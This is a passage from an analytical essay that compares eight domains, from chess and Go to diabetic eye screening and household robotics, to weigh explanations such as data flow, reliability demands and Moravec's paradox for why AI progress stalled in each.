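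In medicine, researchers could compare diabetic eye disease, for which Google bought about half a million grades, with a rare disease that doctors diagnose from the same kind of photograph. The camera and type of model would be the same, but the rare disease might have fainter signs, specialists might disagree about it more, and companies would have less reason to invest in it.

Gulshan and colleagues avoided most of these problems by training on smaller samples of their own images, which kept the disease, cameras and graders the same. Their result shows that a shortage of labelled images can limit a medical model, but can't explain why progress differs between diseases.

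### Eight domains side by side

The table rates eight domains on the main factors, using rough judgements. A stall starts with the first sustained effort and ends when AI matches skilled people or, for proteins, laboratory experiments. The last column counts only the years since 2012, when modern neural networks began to spread.

| Domain | Stock | Flow | Accuracy of the score | Reliability demanded | Years of stall | Since 2012 |
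|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Large | Fast | High | Low | about 40, to 1997 | 0 |
| Go | Large | Fast | High | Low | about 50, to 2016 | 4 |
| NetHack | Large | Fast | High | Low | 5 so far | 5 |
| Research mathematics | Large | Fast | High | Low | about 70, to 2026 | 14 |
| Protein structure | Large | Slow | High | Medium | about 26, to 2020 | 8 |
| Screening for diabetic eye disease | Large | Slow | Medium | High | about 20, to 2016 | 4 |
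| City driving | Large | Slow | Medium | Very high | about 40, to 2024 | 12 |
| Handling household objects | Small | Slow | High | High | 65 so far | 14 |

Mathematics is rated low on the need for reliability because a failed attempt at a proof does little harm, even though a finished proof has to be correct. Driving is rated slow on data flow because serious mistakes are rare, although the cars record data constantly.

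Over the whole period, stalls lasted about 41 years on average in the four domains with fast flow and 38 in the other four. Since 2012 the averages are about 6 and 10 years, which fits the feedback explanation better, but without chess the average for the fast-flow domains rises to 8. The whole-period figures also depend heavily on when research began in each domain. For example, researchers wrote programs to prove theorems in the 1950s, long before computers were powerful enough for research mathematics.

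The table is evidence against some rivals as general explanations. Chess, Go and mathematics stalled for decades even though failed attempts did little harm, so a field can stall without a demand for high reliability. Robot hardware can't explain these stalls either, since none of the three fields needs a robot. If Moravec's paradox explained the stalls, they would be shorter for abstract reasoning than for seeing and moving, but the table shows no such pattern over the whole period.

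Hardware, reliability and evolution could still be causes of slow progress in handling household objects, the domain where they matter most. Little data exists for this domain and new data arrives slowly, but the hardware is also difficult, the standard of reliability is high, and the skills are evolutionarily ancient. Every rival explanation predicts a long stall there, so the domain can't help us choose between them. The missing-algorithms explanation is compatible with all eight rows of the table. The table can't test whether lack of attention slows progress, because companies rarely publish what they spend on each domain.

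With only eight cases, a property could also match the outcomes by luck. A yes-or-no property unrelated to which domains stall would still match at least six of the eight outcomes about 14% of the time. With five such properties, the chance that at least one matches that well is about 54%. Computer use would be a good ninth case because Moravec's paradox predicts slower progress there than the feedback explanation does. It has fast flow and needs no robot, but it depends on precise perception.
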